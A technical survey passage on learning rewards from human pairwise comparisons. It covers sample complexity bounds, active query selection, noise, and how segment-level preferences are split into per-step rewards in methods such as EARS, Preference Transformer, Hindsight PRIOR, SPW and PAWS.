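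### How much of the error is noise?

In the groups that learned a rule, between 14% and 27% of answers departed from it. This is a rough estimate of the error that remains when the features and weights are correct and people know which rule to use. Some departures are probably slips, while others reflect miscalculation or disagreement with the rule. Repeating some questions would help to separate these causes, since a person who disagrees with the rule should depart from it in the same way each time.

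*SP3O* (2026), a method that trains a policy directly from comparisons, collects several evaluators' choices for each pair and uses the share who prefer the first segment to estimate the probability that it is preferred. With ten evaluators and a true probability of 70%, this estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Averaging also hides differences in taste, since a share of 70% could mean that everyone is unsure or that seven people firmly disagree with the other three.

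Simulated answers cannot show that an algorithm's model of choice is wrong if they are generated from that same model. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) samples all its preference labels from a Boltzmann distribution based on the true reward, which is the logistic formula when there are two options. High accuracy on such labels shows that the algorithm can recover weights when its assumptions hold. Even the true weights would predict human answers from the delivery task much less accurately.

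### Human data from 2025 and 2026

Several newer studies collected human comparisons but used them for other measurements. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people each compared 50 pairs of clips for each of two simulated robot tasks, pressing a button and opening a door. They had to choose one clip from each pair. The paper compares policies trained on these answers by different methods. One version of its own method did significantly better than all the alternatives at opening the door.

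The user study in *CRED* gave participants instructions that defined the true reward, then asked them six queries per task. In a tabletop task, for example, passing over electronics carried a weight of −2.0 and passing over fruit only −0.1. The study measured the correlation between the learned reward and the instructed one. The true reward is therefore known, as in the delivery task, but the correlation shows how well a method recovers instructions. People's own preferences may be less consistent or harder to express with the chosen features.

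Muslimani and colleagues derived their pairwise comparisons from other kinds of judgement. For the robot arm and the one-legged robot, they used ratings of single trajectories by seven and six people respectively, and for Gran Turismo they used experts' rankings. Pairs derived from one person's ratings cannot form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, although direct comparisons sometimes do. Converting the ratings also left out pairs with equal ratings, which are probably among the hardest to predict. Held-out accuracy would therefore tend to be higher on pairs like these than on direct comparisons by the same people.

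## How many comparisons are needed, and what helps when there are few?

The studies with people fitted weights from as few as 15 comparisons per person in the mini-golf experiment and as many as 1,812 pooled comparisons in the delivery task. The number needed grows with the number of features and the noise in the answers. It also depends on coverage, which is how much the training comparisons vary in the directions that matter for later segments.

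### The noiseless case

A noiseless answer shows on which side of a hyperplane the weight vector w lies. Predicting preferences is then the problem of learning a half-space, which means finding the boundary between the feature differences a person would accept and those they would reject. Suppose the learned weights are at an angle θ to the true ones, and test differences are equally likely to point in any direction. The two weight vectors then disagree on a fraction θ/180° of the pairs, so 95% accuracy requires an angle of 9°, or a cosine of 0.988.

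With two features, we can calculate exactly how many answers are needed. At first w could point in any direction. If every query cuts the remaining wedge of possible directions in half, n answers leave a wedge of 360°/2ⁿ, or 0.7° after nine answers. Random queries need many more answers, because most of them don't cut the wedge once it is narrow. After n random queries, its average width is 360°/(n + 1), so reaching an average of 1° takes 359 answers.

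Standard results in learning theory extend this to d features. The number of queries needed to reach an error rate of ε on new pairs grows roughly in proportion to d/ε for random queries and d·log(1/ε) for active ones. Both results assume a linear reward and noiseless answers. The active rate also assumes that a query can point in any direction and that test differences are spread evenly over all directions. At an error rate of 5%, 1/ε is 20 and log₂(1/ε) is 4.3, so active querying could need far fewer comparisons.

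Each answer provides at most one bit, so even perfectly chosen queries can't reduce the number of answers needed below a certain minimum. Guaranteeing 95% accuracy for every possible w takes at least 11 answers with 4 features and 109 with 40. These figures come from counting the cones with a 9° half-angle needed to cover all directions.

### The error bound for noisy answers

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error for a linear reward and answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model. If ŵ is the maximum-likelihood estimate and w* the true vector, then with probability at least 1 − δ

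‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²)

where the length on the left is measured relative to the matrix Σ + λI, and Σ is the average of ψᵢψᵢᵀ over the n training comparisons. The terms on the right are as follows:

- d is the number of features, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails.
- B is the greatest length that w may have.
- γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), where L is the greatest length of a feature vector. This is p(1 − p) for a choice with a reward gap of LB. When gaps are large, people nearly always give the same answer, so their answers reveal little about the size of the gap. At LB = 2, 1/γ is 9.5, and at LB = 5 it is 150.
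- λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible when some direction never varied. The term λB² is the price of adding it.
- C is a constant whose value the theorem does not specify.

Because of C, the bound shows how the error scales but does not give the number of comparisons to collect. Ignoring δ and λ, the error is proportional to √(d/n):

| Comparisons | 4 features | 40 features |
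|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 4,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Ignoring the log term, ten times as many features require ten times as many comparisons for the same error. With δ = 5%, the log term adds 3 to d, which reduces that ratio from 10 to about 6. Zhu and colleagues also show that no method can guarantee a policy whose loss shrinks faster than √(d/n) across all problems with a given level of coverage, so the scaling is not just a weakness of the proof.

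How quickly a method recovers w also depends on the assumptions about the data. For a related model with features, *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) derives a requirement of order d·log d comparisons in a special case where the pairs are not chosen adaptively.

### Why a poorly covered direction stays uncertain

The training preferences provide information about w only through the reward gaps w·ψᵢ, so it is natural to measure the error in terms of these gaps. If e = ŵ − w*, then eᵀΣe is the average of (e·ψᵢ)² over the training pairs. With λ = 0, the left side of the bound is therefore the typical error in the predicted reward gap on those pairs. Errors in directions orthogonal to every ψᵢ add nothing to it.

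For a new pair with difference ψ, the error in the predicted gap is at most the training error multiplied by √(ψᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹ψ), which measures how unfamiliar the pair is. Suppose speed and clearance vary independently in training, with average squared differences of 1 and 0.01, and the training error is 0.1. The predicted gap is off by at most 0.1 for a new pair that differs by one unit of speed, but by up to 1.0 for a pair that differs by one unit of clearance, which is enough to reverse many predictions. If clearance never varied in training, the bound for the second pair would grow without limit as λ approaches zero.

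Fixing this with more of the same data takes many comparisons. With 400 such comparisons, the squared clearance differences add up to 4. Halving the error on the clearance weight requires a total of 16, which would take 1,200 more comparisons of the old kind, or just 12 in which clearance differs by a full unit, provided the answers to those 12 are not already predictable. Some analyses exclude the problem by assumption. For example, *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) assumes that feature vectors are Gaussian with a covariance that leaves some variation in every direction.

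A small error in the reward gap matters only if the true gap is also small. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, use this to bound test accuracy directly. For any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − D·(complexity) / (k²·connectivity)

D is an unspecified constant. The complexity term falls as the number of comparisons grows and rises with the flexibility of the reward model. Each pair of candidate rewards has a ratio, which is how much they differ on the training comparisons divided by how much they differ on the test distribution. Connectivity is the smallest of these ratios. For a linear reward, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, so the worst-covered direction determines its value.

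One study compared four datasets of human and AI preferences over text by training a linear reward on 10,000 pairs from each and testing every reward on the same UltraFeedback pairs.

| Training data | Average gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

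The first two datasets focus on safety, while the test pairs cover general instructions. SHP has smaller gaps than either but much better connectivity, and it gave higher accuracy. UltraFeedback, with large gaps and fairly good connectivity, gave the highest accuracy. All four datasets had the same number of comparisons, so the spread of 8 percentage points comes from which comparisons were used. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of gap size and connectivity properly. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the accuracies do not measure agreement with people.

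### Choosing the next comparison

Active query selection tries to improve coverage on purpose. Biyik and colleagues describe a loop with four steps:

1. Draw sample weight vectors from the current distribution over w.
2. For each candidate pair, calculate the probability that each sample gives to each answer.
3. Score the candidates and show the person the one with the highest score.
4. Update the distribution with the answer and repeat.

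Methods differ mainly in how they score a pair. Volume removal, which Sadigh and colleagues used, calculates how much probability each answer would remove from the current candidates before rescaling, and uses the smaller amount as the score. In the noiseless case, it favours queries that cut the cone of consistent weights in half. With noisy answers, it can favour a useless query. Take the cautious and impatient candidates from the first example, each with a probability of 50%, which predict a choice of segment A with probabilities of 0.69 and 0.12. Choosing A would remove 0.60 of the probability and choosing B would remove 0.40, so the score is 0.40. A pair of identical clips would reveal nothing about the weights, yet it scores 0.50, because every candidate gives the two answers equal probability and loses half its own probability either way.

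Information gain avoids this. It is the expected fall in uncertainty about w, which equals the uncertainty in the answer when predictions are averaged over all candidates, minus the average uncertainty that remains if w is known. The first example gives 0.97 − 0.71 = 0.26 bits, and the identical clips give 1 − 1 = 0. Biyik and colleagues adopted information gain because earlier work had found that volume removal could fail and that results were consistently better without it. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the unfamiliarity factor √(ψᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹ψ) from above, which is simpler and needs no samples of w.

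The person has to wait while the system finds the best question. Biyik and colleagues therefore select ten questions at once from a pool of 500,000 ready-made pairs. They keep the 200 with the highest information gain, then choose ten that are unlike each other. Their best method, a determinantal point process, scores a batch by the determinant of a matrix built from the questions' similarities and gains. If two questions have equal gains and a similarity of 0.9, the determinant is proportional to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. At a similarity of 0.1, it is proportional to 0.99, so the less similar questions score higher.

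In four simulated tasks, generating questions one at a time took 36 to 146 seconds per question, compared with about 3 seconds in batches. In the driving task, four minutes would be enough to generate about 6 questions one at a time or 70 in batches, not counting the time to answer. The learner gains somewhat less from each answer with batches, because later questions in a batch are chosen before the earlier ones are answered. Even so, over the first four minutes, the simulated learner came closer to the true weights with batches than with single active questions or random ones.

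Ten people then answered 150 questions each in two tasks with four features. Biyik and colleagues judged that about 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and 100 for tossing an object into a basket. They judged this by watching the resulting behaviour, not by testing on held-out data, so the numbers are a rough guide. The mini-golf study gives more direct evidence. The reward learned from active queries predicted people's held-out choices better than one learned from random queries.

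Noise reduces the benefit of actively selecting pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer with probability p carries information about w proportional to p(1 − p)|ψ|², which is never more than |ψ|²/4. If features are bounded, the error therefore cannot fall faster than 1/√n, whichever pairs we choose. Active selection can still reduce the error by covering neglected directions, but the d·log(1/ε) rate applies only when answers are noise-free or when the chance of a wrong answer stays well below one half even for close pairs.

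### When the selection misleads

The scores are calculated as if the reward model were correct. If it is not, active selection can concentrate the data where the model is most wrong. Suppose a driver's dislike of lane offset grows with its square, so that the penalty is 0.25 for half a metre and 9 for three metres, while one unit of speed is worth 1. A linear reward has a fixed penalty per metre, and the best value is 0.5 for half-metre offsets but 3 for three-metre ones. Selecting by information gain favours larger differences in offset, because under the model they separate the candidate weights more decisively. With a learned penalty of 3 per metre, a half-metre drift that gains one unit of speed scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which wrongly predicts that the driver would reject it. The driver would accept it, because its true score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Random clips of ordinary driving would have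 led to the right prediction.

Pukdee and colleagues prove the general result behind this example. When no reward fits the true choice probabilities, Bradley–Terry training finds the closest fit on average over the pairs that people compared. Changing the selection of pairs therefore changes the fitted reward, even with unlimited data. In their simulation with preferences that the model could not represent, predicted choice probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average after 131,072 comparisons, compared with 2.8 when the model was correct. Mixing random comparisons into an actively chosen sequence gives some protection, and a drop in accuracy on the random ones suggests that the model does not fit.

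### Learning from imagined trajectories

The noiseless linear program that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed is part of EARS (Experience-free Autonomous Reward Specification), a method that learns a reward without any real trajectories. First, two language models hold a structured conversation, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. From a description of the task and the available measurements, they write a small set of features as Python functions and guess the range of each feature's total over a run.

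The second stage creates imagined trajectories, which are lists of feature totals drawn at random from these ranges. The algorithm considers pairs that differ in at most two features, selects the pair on which candidate rewards disagree most, and asks for a preference. It then fits linear weights. Because the algorithm draws each feature independently, every feature varies and no two always move together, which removes the two main causes of poor coverage. However, many imagined trajectories are physically impossible. The experiments used only simulated answers and answers from a language model, so it remains unclear whether people can judge such trajectories sensibly.

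The three test tasks were setting pandemic lockdowns, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and controlling vehicles on a motorway, each with two true rewards. The researchers measured the TAC against the true reward on 500 real trajectories, saved while a policy was being trained on that reward. The simulated answers covered either 1,000 comparisons without noise or 2,000 with noise. In another version, a language model answered the questions after reading the kind of description of the goals that a careful person might write. For the baseline, the researchers gave a language model the same description and asked it to write a reward function directly. The table covers four of the six true rewards.

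| Task and true reward | Direct prompting | EARS, language-model answers | EARS, 2,000 noisy simulated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdowns, health against restrictions | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Insulin, health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Insulin, cost of treatment | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Traffic, speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

In the traffic task, 1,000 noiseless comparisons gave the same TAC as the noisy ones, 0.90, which means the reward orders 95% of pairs correctly if there are no ties. The two remaining rewards were harder. On the one that added a political penalty for tightening lockdowns when few people are infected, EARS reached a TAC of 0.73 with noisy simulated answers, but only 0.32 with language-model answers based on a much more detailed description. On the one that combined traffic speed with safe distances, EARS did worse than direct prompting from the realistic description.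 Each result is an average of only three runs.

The simulated answers leaked information about the correct test ranking into the training labels. The true rewards score real steps, so they cannot score an imagined list of totals. The researchers therefore answered the questions with a substitute reward, which they fitted to the features to best reproduce the true ranking of the 500 evaluation trajectories. They also used those trajectories to set the noise level. The resulting TAC measures how well EARS recovers a reward tuned to the test set, and probably overstates how well it would rank new trajectories. If the substitute was a weighted sum of a few features, it could not have memorised all 124,750 pairs, but it could still have fitted the behaviour in that set and been wrong elsewhere. Fitting it to separate trajectories would have avoided the leak.

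The language-model answers involved no such fitting, so they are a better test of EARS. Their higher scores in both insulin cases show that EARS can do well without the leak. But for the lockdown reward with the political penalty, the simulated result was far better than the result from a version usable in practice, which suggests that simulated results can be too optimistic.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also compared EARS's learning curves with those of two methods that learn from real trajectories. EARS needed substantially fewer comparisons than a network that received the measurements of every step, and it usually matched or beat a network that received only their totals. These results don't show that imagined trajectories are better than real ones, because EARS also used designed features, a linear reward and active selection, while the other two methods used raw measurements, neural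 networks and random pairs. In the insulin task, the network that received every step's measurements had more than half a million inputs (5,760 steps with 96 measurements each).

The designed features appear to account for much of the advantage. When EARS drew imagined trajectories from the raw measurements instead, its TAC in the insulin task fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for one reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 for the other. The researchers attribute this to active selection, which kept choosing pairs that differed in irrelevant measurements. Candidate rewards disagreed strongly about those pairs, but the answers revealed little about the true objective.

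### Other remedies

Some remedies collect more information about the person, while others fill the gap with assumptions.

| Remedy | New information about the person? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection | Yes, more per answer | The reward model is right |
| Rankings and group comparisons | Rankings yes, groups only through clearer answers | People can judge several clips together |
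| The person's own demonstrations | Yes | People demonstrate what they want |
| Data from other people or tasks | No | The person or task resembles the earlier ones |
| Pseudo-labels | No | The current reward is already mostly right |
| Planning under uncertainty | Only through the new clips it creates | The uncertainty estimates are sound |

A ranking of four clips has 24 possible outcomes, so it can provide up to 4.6 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a pair. The six pairwise comparisons it contains are not independent. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for models fitted to such pairs, but n is the number of rankings, so their guarantee does not improve with longer rankings. They also show that, with enough data, fitting the ranking as a whole is more efficient than splitting it into pairs. People can keep only a few items in mind, and the researchers cite advice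 to rank no more than seven.

In a group comparison, the respondent sees several clips on each side and chooses the better group. The answer is still a single bit, but averaging over nine clips per side shrinks incidental differences in traffic or scenery to a third of their usual size, so the answer depends more on the feature the designer wants to test. Another way to get more from each question is to ask for the reason behind the choice.

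In the Bayesian approach, a demonstration can set the prior before the first comparison. If it raised the probability of the cautious weights from 50% to 85%, it would have the same effect as the driver's choice of segment A in the first example. But Biyik and colleagues cite work in which people's preferences about a robot's behaviour differed from their own demonstrations, so a strong prior based on demonstrations could be wrong.

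Data from other people can reduce the number of weights to learn. LoRe and CoPL both rely on what earlier users have in common. If earlier users' preferences show that 4 combinations of 40 features are enough, the √(d/n) scaling suggests that a new user needs a tenth as many comparisons. For someone whose taste lies outside those combinations, part of the error will remain however many comparisons they make. The error bound in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* likewise includes a sampling error that disappears as comparisons accumulate and an error from inaccurate features that remains.

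Semi-supervised methods add **pseudo-labels**, which are the current reward's high-confidence predictions on new pairs, and train on them as if the person had given them. For a linear reward and noiseless answers, a pseudo-label adds nothing on pairs that the real answers already settle, and it is a guess on the others. In the earlier two-feature example, the answers left the ratio w₁/w₂ between 1 and 3, and the slower segment was the better guess for the pair (1, −2), with a probability of 69%. Adding that guess as a label would exclude every ratio above 2. If the driver's true ratio is 2.5, this rules out the correct weights, and only a contradictory answer could reveal the error. With neural networks, pseudo-labels can help by making predictions consistent across similar clips, but this too relies on an assumption about which clips are similar.

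*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses an earlier stage, the behaviour that produces the clips. The agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to predict the results of its actions when planning. It scores each plan by its predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the environment and the long-term value. The bonus steers the agent towards unfamiliar behaviour. When the agent chooses clips for comparison, it also favours those with high predicted reward and high uncertainty.

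On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, UBP2 had an average success rate of 76.1% over training, compared with 60.8% to 62.6% for three alternatives. One alternative, UBP2 without the uncertainty bonuses and the special choice of clips, scored 62.6%. The labels came from the simulator's true reward, and the study measured task success, so it does not show how well the learned reward would predict a person's choices. The theoretical guarantee is likewise stated in terms of practice episodes instead of comparisons.

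When components were removed one at a time, the average was still 75.5% without the bonus for uncertainty about the reward. It fell to 69.8% without the bonus for uncertainty about the environment, and to 69.3% without the special choice of clips. Most of the benefit of the planning bonuses therefore came from learning how the robot's world works, which requires no answers from a person. The choice of clips made better use of the available answers.

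## Do weights learned from whole segments hold for single steps and for segments of other lengths?

Better-chosen comparisons improve the estimate of which segment has the higher total reward, but an agent in training receives a reward after every step, and its episodes may be much longer than the clips that people compared. With a few well-chosen features, the learned weights carry over directly, because the same w scores one step, fifty steps or a whole trajectory. A neural network can predict every segment's total correctly and still assign the wrong rewards to individual steps.

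### Many step rewards fit the same answers

A comparison constrains only the difference between two totals. Suppose a person watches two clips of two steps each. In clip A a robot arm reaches for a cup and then grasps it, and in clip B it waits for both steps. The person prefers A. At least three sets of step rewards explain this equally well:

| | Reach | Grasp | Wait | Total of A minus total of B | Grasp minus reach |
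|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Second reward | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Third reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

All three rewards predict that A is chosen with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88, so they have the same cross-entropy loss. But they assign completely different values to single steps. An agent trained on the second reward earns the most by reaching repeatedly without ever grasping.

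More comparisons help only if they separate the two steps, for example by comparing "reach, wait" with "wait, grasp". If every grasp in the data comes with a reach, the two steps are like features that always vary together, and their weights cannot be determined separately, however many comparisons are collected. A held-out test on more clips of this kind would not reveal the problem, because all three rewards would get the same score.

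A preference also leaves open which of the two clips should have its reward changed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which learns a correction to a hand-written reward, notes that a wrong ranking can be fixed by either raising the preferred trajectory's reward or lowering the rejected one's. Its method favours lowering the rejected one's because it assumes that errors in hand-written rewards are usually overestimates.

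A linear reward with the car's three features leaves much less freedom in how a segment's total is divided among its steps. In the overtaking segment from the first example, closeness lowers the total reward by 1.2. That reduction must come from the two steps when the vehicles were close, because the feature is zero on the others.

### The invisible constant

As the delivery experiment showed, comparisons between segments of equal length cannot reveal a constant c added to the reward of every step. The constant matters once the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, and it can take a route of 5 steps or one of 50:

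| Constant added per step | Total for 5 steps | Total for 50 steps | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −50 | Short |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | −25 | Short |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 2 | 5 | 50 | Long |

With c = 2, the best plan is never to arrive, as with the delivery van, and discounting does not change this. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, wandering forever earns a total discounted reward of 100, while the short route earns 4.9.

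The constant c is the weight on a feature that equals 1 at every step. This feature has the same total in both segments of any equal-length pair, so it is an extreme case of a feature that never varied. The car's three features include no such constant, so c is assumed to be zero, and the weights cannot represent a driver's dislike of long journeys as such. Other features can also add up to a constant. On a three-lane road, a designer might use one feature for each lane, equal to 1 when the car is in that lane and 0 otherwise. Exactly one of them is 1 at any step, so adding 2 to all three weights adds 2 to the reward at every step.

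The problem disappears if all episodes have the same length, because the constant then changes nothing. Comparisons between segments of different lengths can reveal the constant, provided that people judge by total reward. Using segments that run past the end of the task, where the reward is zero, can also remove the problem, as in the delivery experiment.

### When the learned reward is really an advantage

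The constant also determines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox and colleagues give an example with a reward of −1 per step. One two-step segment heads toward the goal and another heads away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, but their regrets are 0 and 4. People who judge by regret choose the first segment 98% of the time, while the partial return model with the true reward predicts 50%.

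To fit such answers, the algorithm has to score the steps themselves differently. The function it learns approximates the optimal advantage, which is the negative of a step's regret:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In the example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. The algorithm then passes these advantages to reinforcement learning as if they were rewards.

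Using advantages as rewards does no harm to the final policy if the advantages are exact. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so the highest possible total is 0, and an agent reaches it only by choosing a best action every time. This holds for any discount factor. Training can even become easier, because the score at each step immediately shows whether the action was right. In 100 grid worlds, the standard Q-learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantage than with the true reward. Knox and colleagues had fitted that advantage to 100,000 noiseless answers, far more than any person would give. They also point out that the training is unnecessary in principle, since the agent could take the highest-scoring action in each state.

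Learned advantages contain errors, and the preference answers don't determine what constant is added to every advantage. Knox and colleagues trace the resulting damage to loops, meaning behaviour that starts and ends in the same state. If some loop has a positive total, an agent without discounting can repeat it for unlimited reward, so it never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, the agent finishes once that gives a higher total than continuing. Never finishing is harmful when the task should end, and finishing is harmful when the task should go on indefinitely. In the example, standing still has an advantage of −1, so adding a constant above 1 gives it a positive reward. The table of routes has the same threshold.

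The researchers ran 1,080 simulations in 90 small grid worlds, comparing agents that trained on the learned function with agents that took the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the best loop's total and whether the correct policy finishes the task together predicted which did better. Including zero-reward steps after the end of the task moved the best score in each state closer to zero, but not all the way. The researchers conclude that the wrong assumption is not ruinous on average, but warn that it often adds an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing.

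An advantage also transfers poorly to new surroundings. If the destination moves to the other end of the road, the step that scored 0 should now score −2, whereas a reward of −1 per step is still correct. A learned function can therefore train a good policy on the original map but a poor one on a new map.

Chatbot training avoids the loop problem for a different reason. Knox and colleagues observe that several well-known language models were trained as if each response were a complete task. Training therefore favours the highest-scoring response to the current message, and adding a constant to every score does not change which response that is.

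### Learning which steps matter

Preference Transformer learns an importance weight for each time step from the pairwise preferences. A transformer, a network that relates the elements of a sequence to one another, gives each step a reward based on that step and the earlier ones. A second layer sets the importance weights, which add up to 1 in each segment, so the segment's score is a weighted average of the rewards instead of their sum.

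A policy trained on the result receives only the rewards, not the importance weights. This creates a new ambiguity, because the answers constrain only the products of weight and reward. For example, two steps with importance weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards of 1 and 1 have a score of 1, as do two steps with importance weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and rewards of 1.6 and 0.4. The policy receives equal rewards for both steps in the first case, but four times as much reward for one step as for the other in the second. Because the score is a weighted average, adding a constant c to every step's reward also raises every segment's score by c, so even comparisons between segments of different lengths can't identify c.

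Kim and colleagues, who developed Preference Transformer, supplied the human answers themselves, 100 to 1,000 per task. They then trained policies on recorded data with each learned reward. The scores below are averages over four tasks per group:

| Tasks | Reward from current step only | Reward with memory, equal weights | Preference Transformer | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
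| Walking and hopping | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot manipulation | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The gain is large in the mazes and small in manipulation. In plots from one maze, the importance weights peak when the agent turns towards the goal or flips over. A person might plausibly notice these moments, but the plots are illustrations and do not measure what people attended to. The model's memory may explain some of the gain. After 300 answers, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do double backflips. A reward based only on the current step could not teach this, because a single step does not show how many flips came before.

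A related approach estimates how much each step matters from a model of the environment instead of from the preference answers. *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2022) trained a transformer to predict a segment's last state from the earlier ones and used its attention, the weight it places on each earlier state, as a guide to the rewards. Verma and Metcalf (2024) developed the idea further in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*. They argue that with too few answers, a learned reward can score whole segments correctly but divide the total wrongly among their steps, and that such rewards fail outside the training data.

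Hindsight PRIOR sets a target reward for each step by multiplying the segment's predicted total by that step's share of the attention. If the total is 10 and the shares are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the targets for the four steps are 1, 1, 6 and 2. The training loss is the usual cross-entropy plus a penalty for the squared distance between the predicted step rewards and these targets. Since attention is never negative, every target has the same sign as the total, so a good step in a segment with a negative total gets a negative target.

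On simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, the method's success rate averaged 0.66 relative to training on the true reward, compared with 0.53 to 0.56 for four alternatives. On movement tasks, its relative return averaged 0.59, compared with 0.48 to 0.55. Giving every step an equal share of the reward did about as well as the underlying method without redistribution, so the attention contributed something. When the penalty almost entirely outweighed the preferences, the agent learned nothing. All the preferences were generated from the true reward, so the experiments do not test the main assumption, that the steps most useful for predicting the future are also the ones that matter to a person. Verma and Metcalf name this as a limitation.

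### Taking the importance weights from a demonstration

A demonstration can supply information about single steps that comparisons lack. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use one expert demonstration to set the importance weights before they fit the reward. Their method, Search-Based Preference Weighting (SPW), works as follows:

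1. For each step t of a compared segment, find the most similar combination of state and action in the demonstration and record the distance dₜ.
2. Turn the distances into importance weights that add up to 1: exp(−dₜ/τ) divided by the sum of this quantity over all steps in the segment.
3. Score the segment by the weighted sum of its step rewards.
4. Put the two scores into the Bradley–Terry model and fit the reward network to the answers with cross-entropy.
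5. Train a policy on the unweighted step rewards.

The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights favour the closest steps. With τ = 0.7, distances of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A very large τ makes the weights equal and restores the standard model. The researchers tried five settings, and 0.7 gave the best results.

SPW fixes its importance weights before training, so it avoids the trade-off between weight and reward in Preference Transformer. But the weights are higher for steps that resemble expert behaviour. If a person rejects a clip because the arm knocks over the cup in the third step, which is far from anything in the demonstration, that step has only 9% of the influence on the score with the weights above. The competent first step gets most of the blame. The method therefore suits preferences that depend on progress better than those that depend on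 a single bad mistake.

Averaged over eight Meta-World tasks, the success rates were:

| Method | Uses the demonstration? | 100 answers | 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | No | 45% | 42% |
| Preference Transformer | No | 34% | 39% |
| LiRE, which learns from ranked lists | No | 54% | 56% |
| D-REX, which adds artificial pairs with the expert | Yes | 47% | 45% |
| SPW | Yes | 62% | 69% |

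Preference Transformer did worse here than the standard model, although it did better in its own paper's tests on other tasks, so its advantage depends on the setting. Standard deviations between training runs were often above 10 percentage points. In two tasks with 200 answers from experienced annotators, SPW succeeded in 56% and 70% of attempts, compared with 19% and 39% for Preference Transformer.

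The way the weights enter the calculation also matters. When Gao and colleagues put the same demonstration-based weights into Hindsight PRIOR's penalty, the average success rate in three tasks with 200 answers was 36%, compared with 61% for SPW. They suspect that the penalty conflicts with the preference loss.

They also compared the learned rewards with the true ones, which few studies of this kind do. In one task, the standard model gave most steps a middling reward, although the true reward was low for most steps and high for a few. The difference between the learned and true reward distributions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 4.46 for the standard model and 0.48 for SPW. This measure doesn't depend on which step received which reward, so a model that gave the right values to the wrong steps would also score well. Plots of individual segments in two other tasks show SPW's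 rewards rising and falling with the true ones, which is more direct evidence but covers few examples.

### Updating the policy on whole segments

*PAWS*, by contrast, trains the policy using only segment totals, not single-step scores. It fits an advantage to the answers as a sum over each segment, then weights each segment by exp(total/λ). The policy learns to imitate all the actions in a segment with that weight. For example, with λ = 1, segments with totals of 2, 1 and −1 have 71%, 26% and 4% of the influence. How a total is split among the steps doesn't affect training. Adding the same constant to every step's score also has no effect if the segments are equally long, because it multiplies all the weights by the same factor.

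The method chooses λ so that a fixed share of the data effectively contributes to the policy (10% in the Meta-World experiments). With a small λ, only a few segments would influence the policy, while a large λ would make it copy good and bad behaviour alike.

Over ten Meta-World tasks with 500 simulated answers, the method had an average success rate of 78%, compared with 73.5% for Preference Transformer and 57% for plain imitation of the data. With 50 answers, its lead over Preference Transformer was less than two points. The most informative test kept the learned advantage function the same in kind and changed only how the policy used it:

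| Answers | Network | Updates on single steps | Updates on segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Simple network | 40% | 51% |
| 50 | Transformer | 44% | 52% |
| 500 | Simple network | 67% | 78% |
| 500 | Transformer | 63% | 78% |

The gap of 8 to 15 points suggests that step scores are less reliable than their totals. In a separate check, the researchers ranked segments by how likely each policy was to take the recorded actions, and correlated that ranking with an expert policy's. The correlation was 0.22 after segment updates and 0.05 after single-step updates, so both policies reproduced the expert's ranking poorly.

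The data suited segment updates because each segment came from one of four policies of different skill, so its actions tended to be all good or all bad. If a segment combines an excellent approach with a clumsy grasp, the method imitates both equally. The paper acknowledges this and predicts that single-step weights will do better when action quality varies within a segment.

### Changing the segment length

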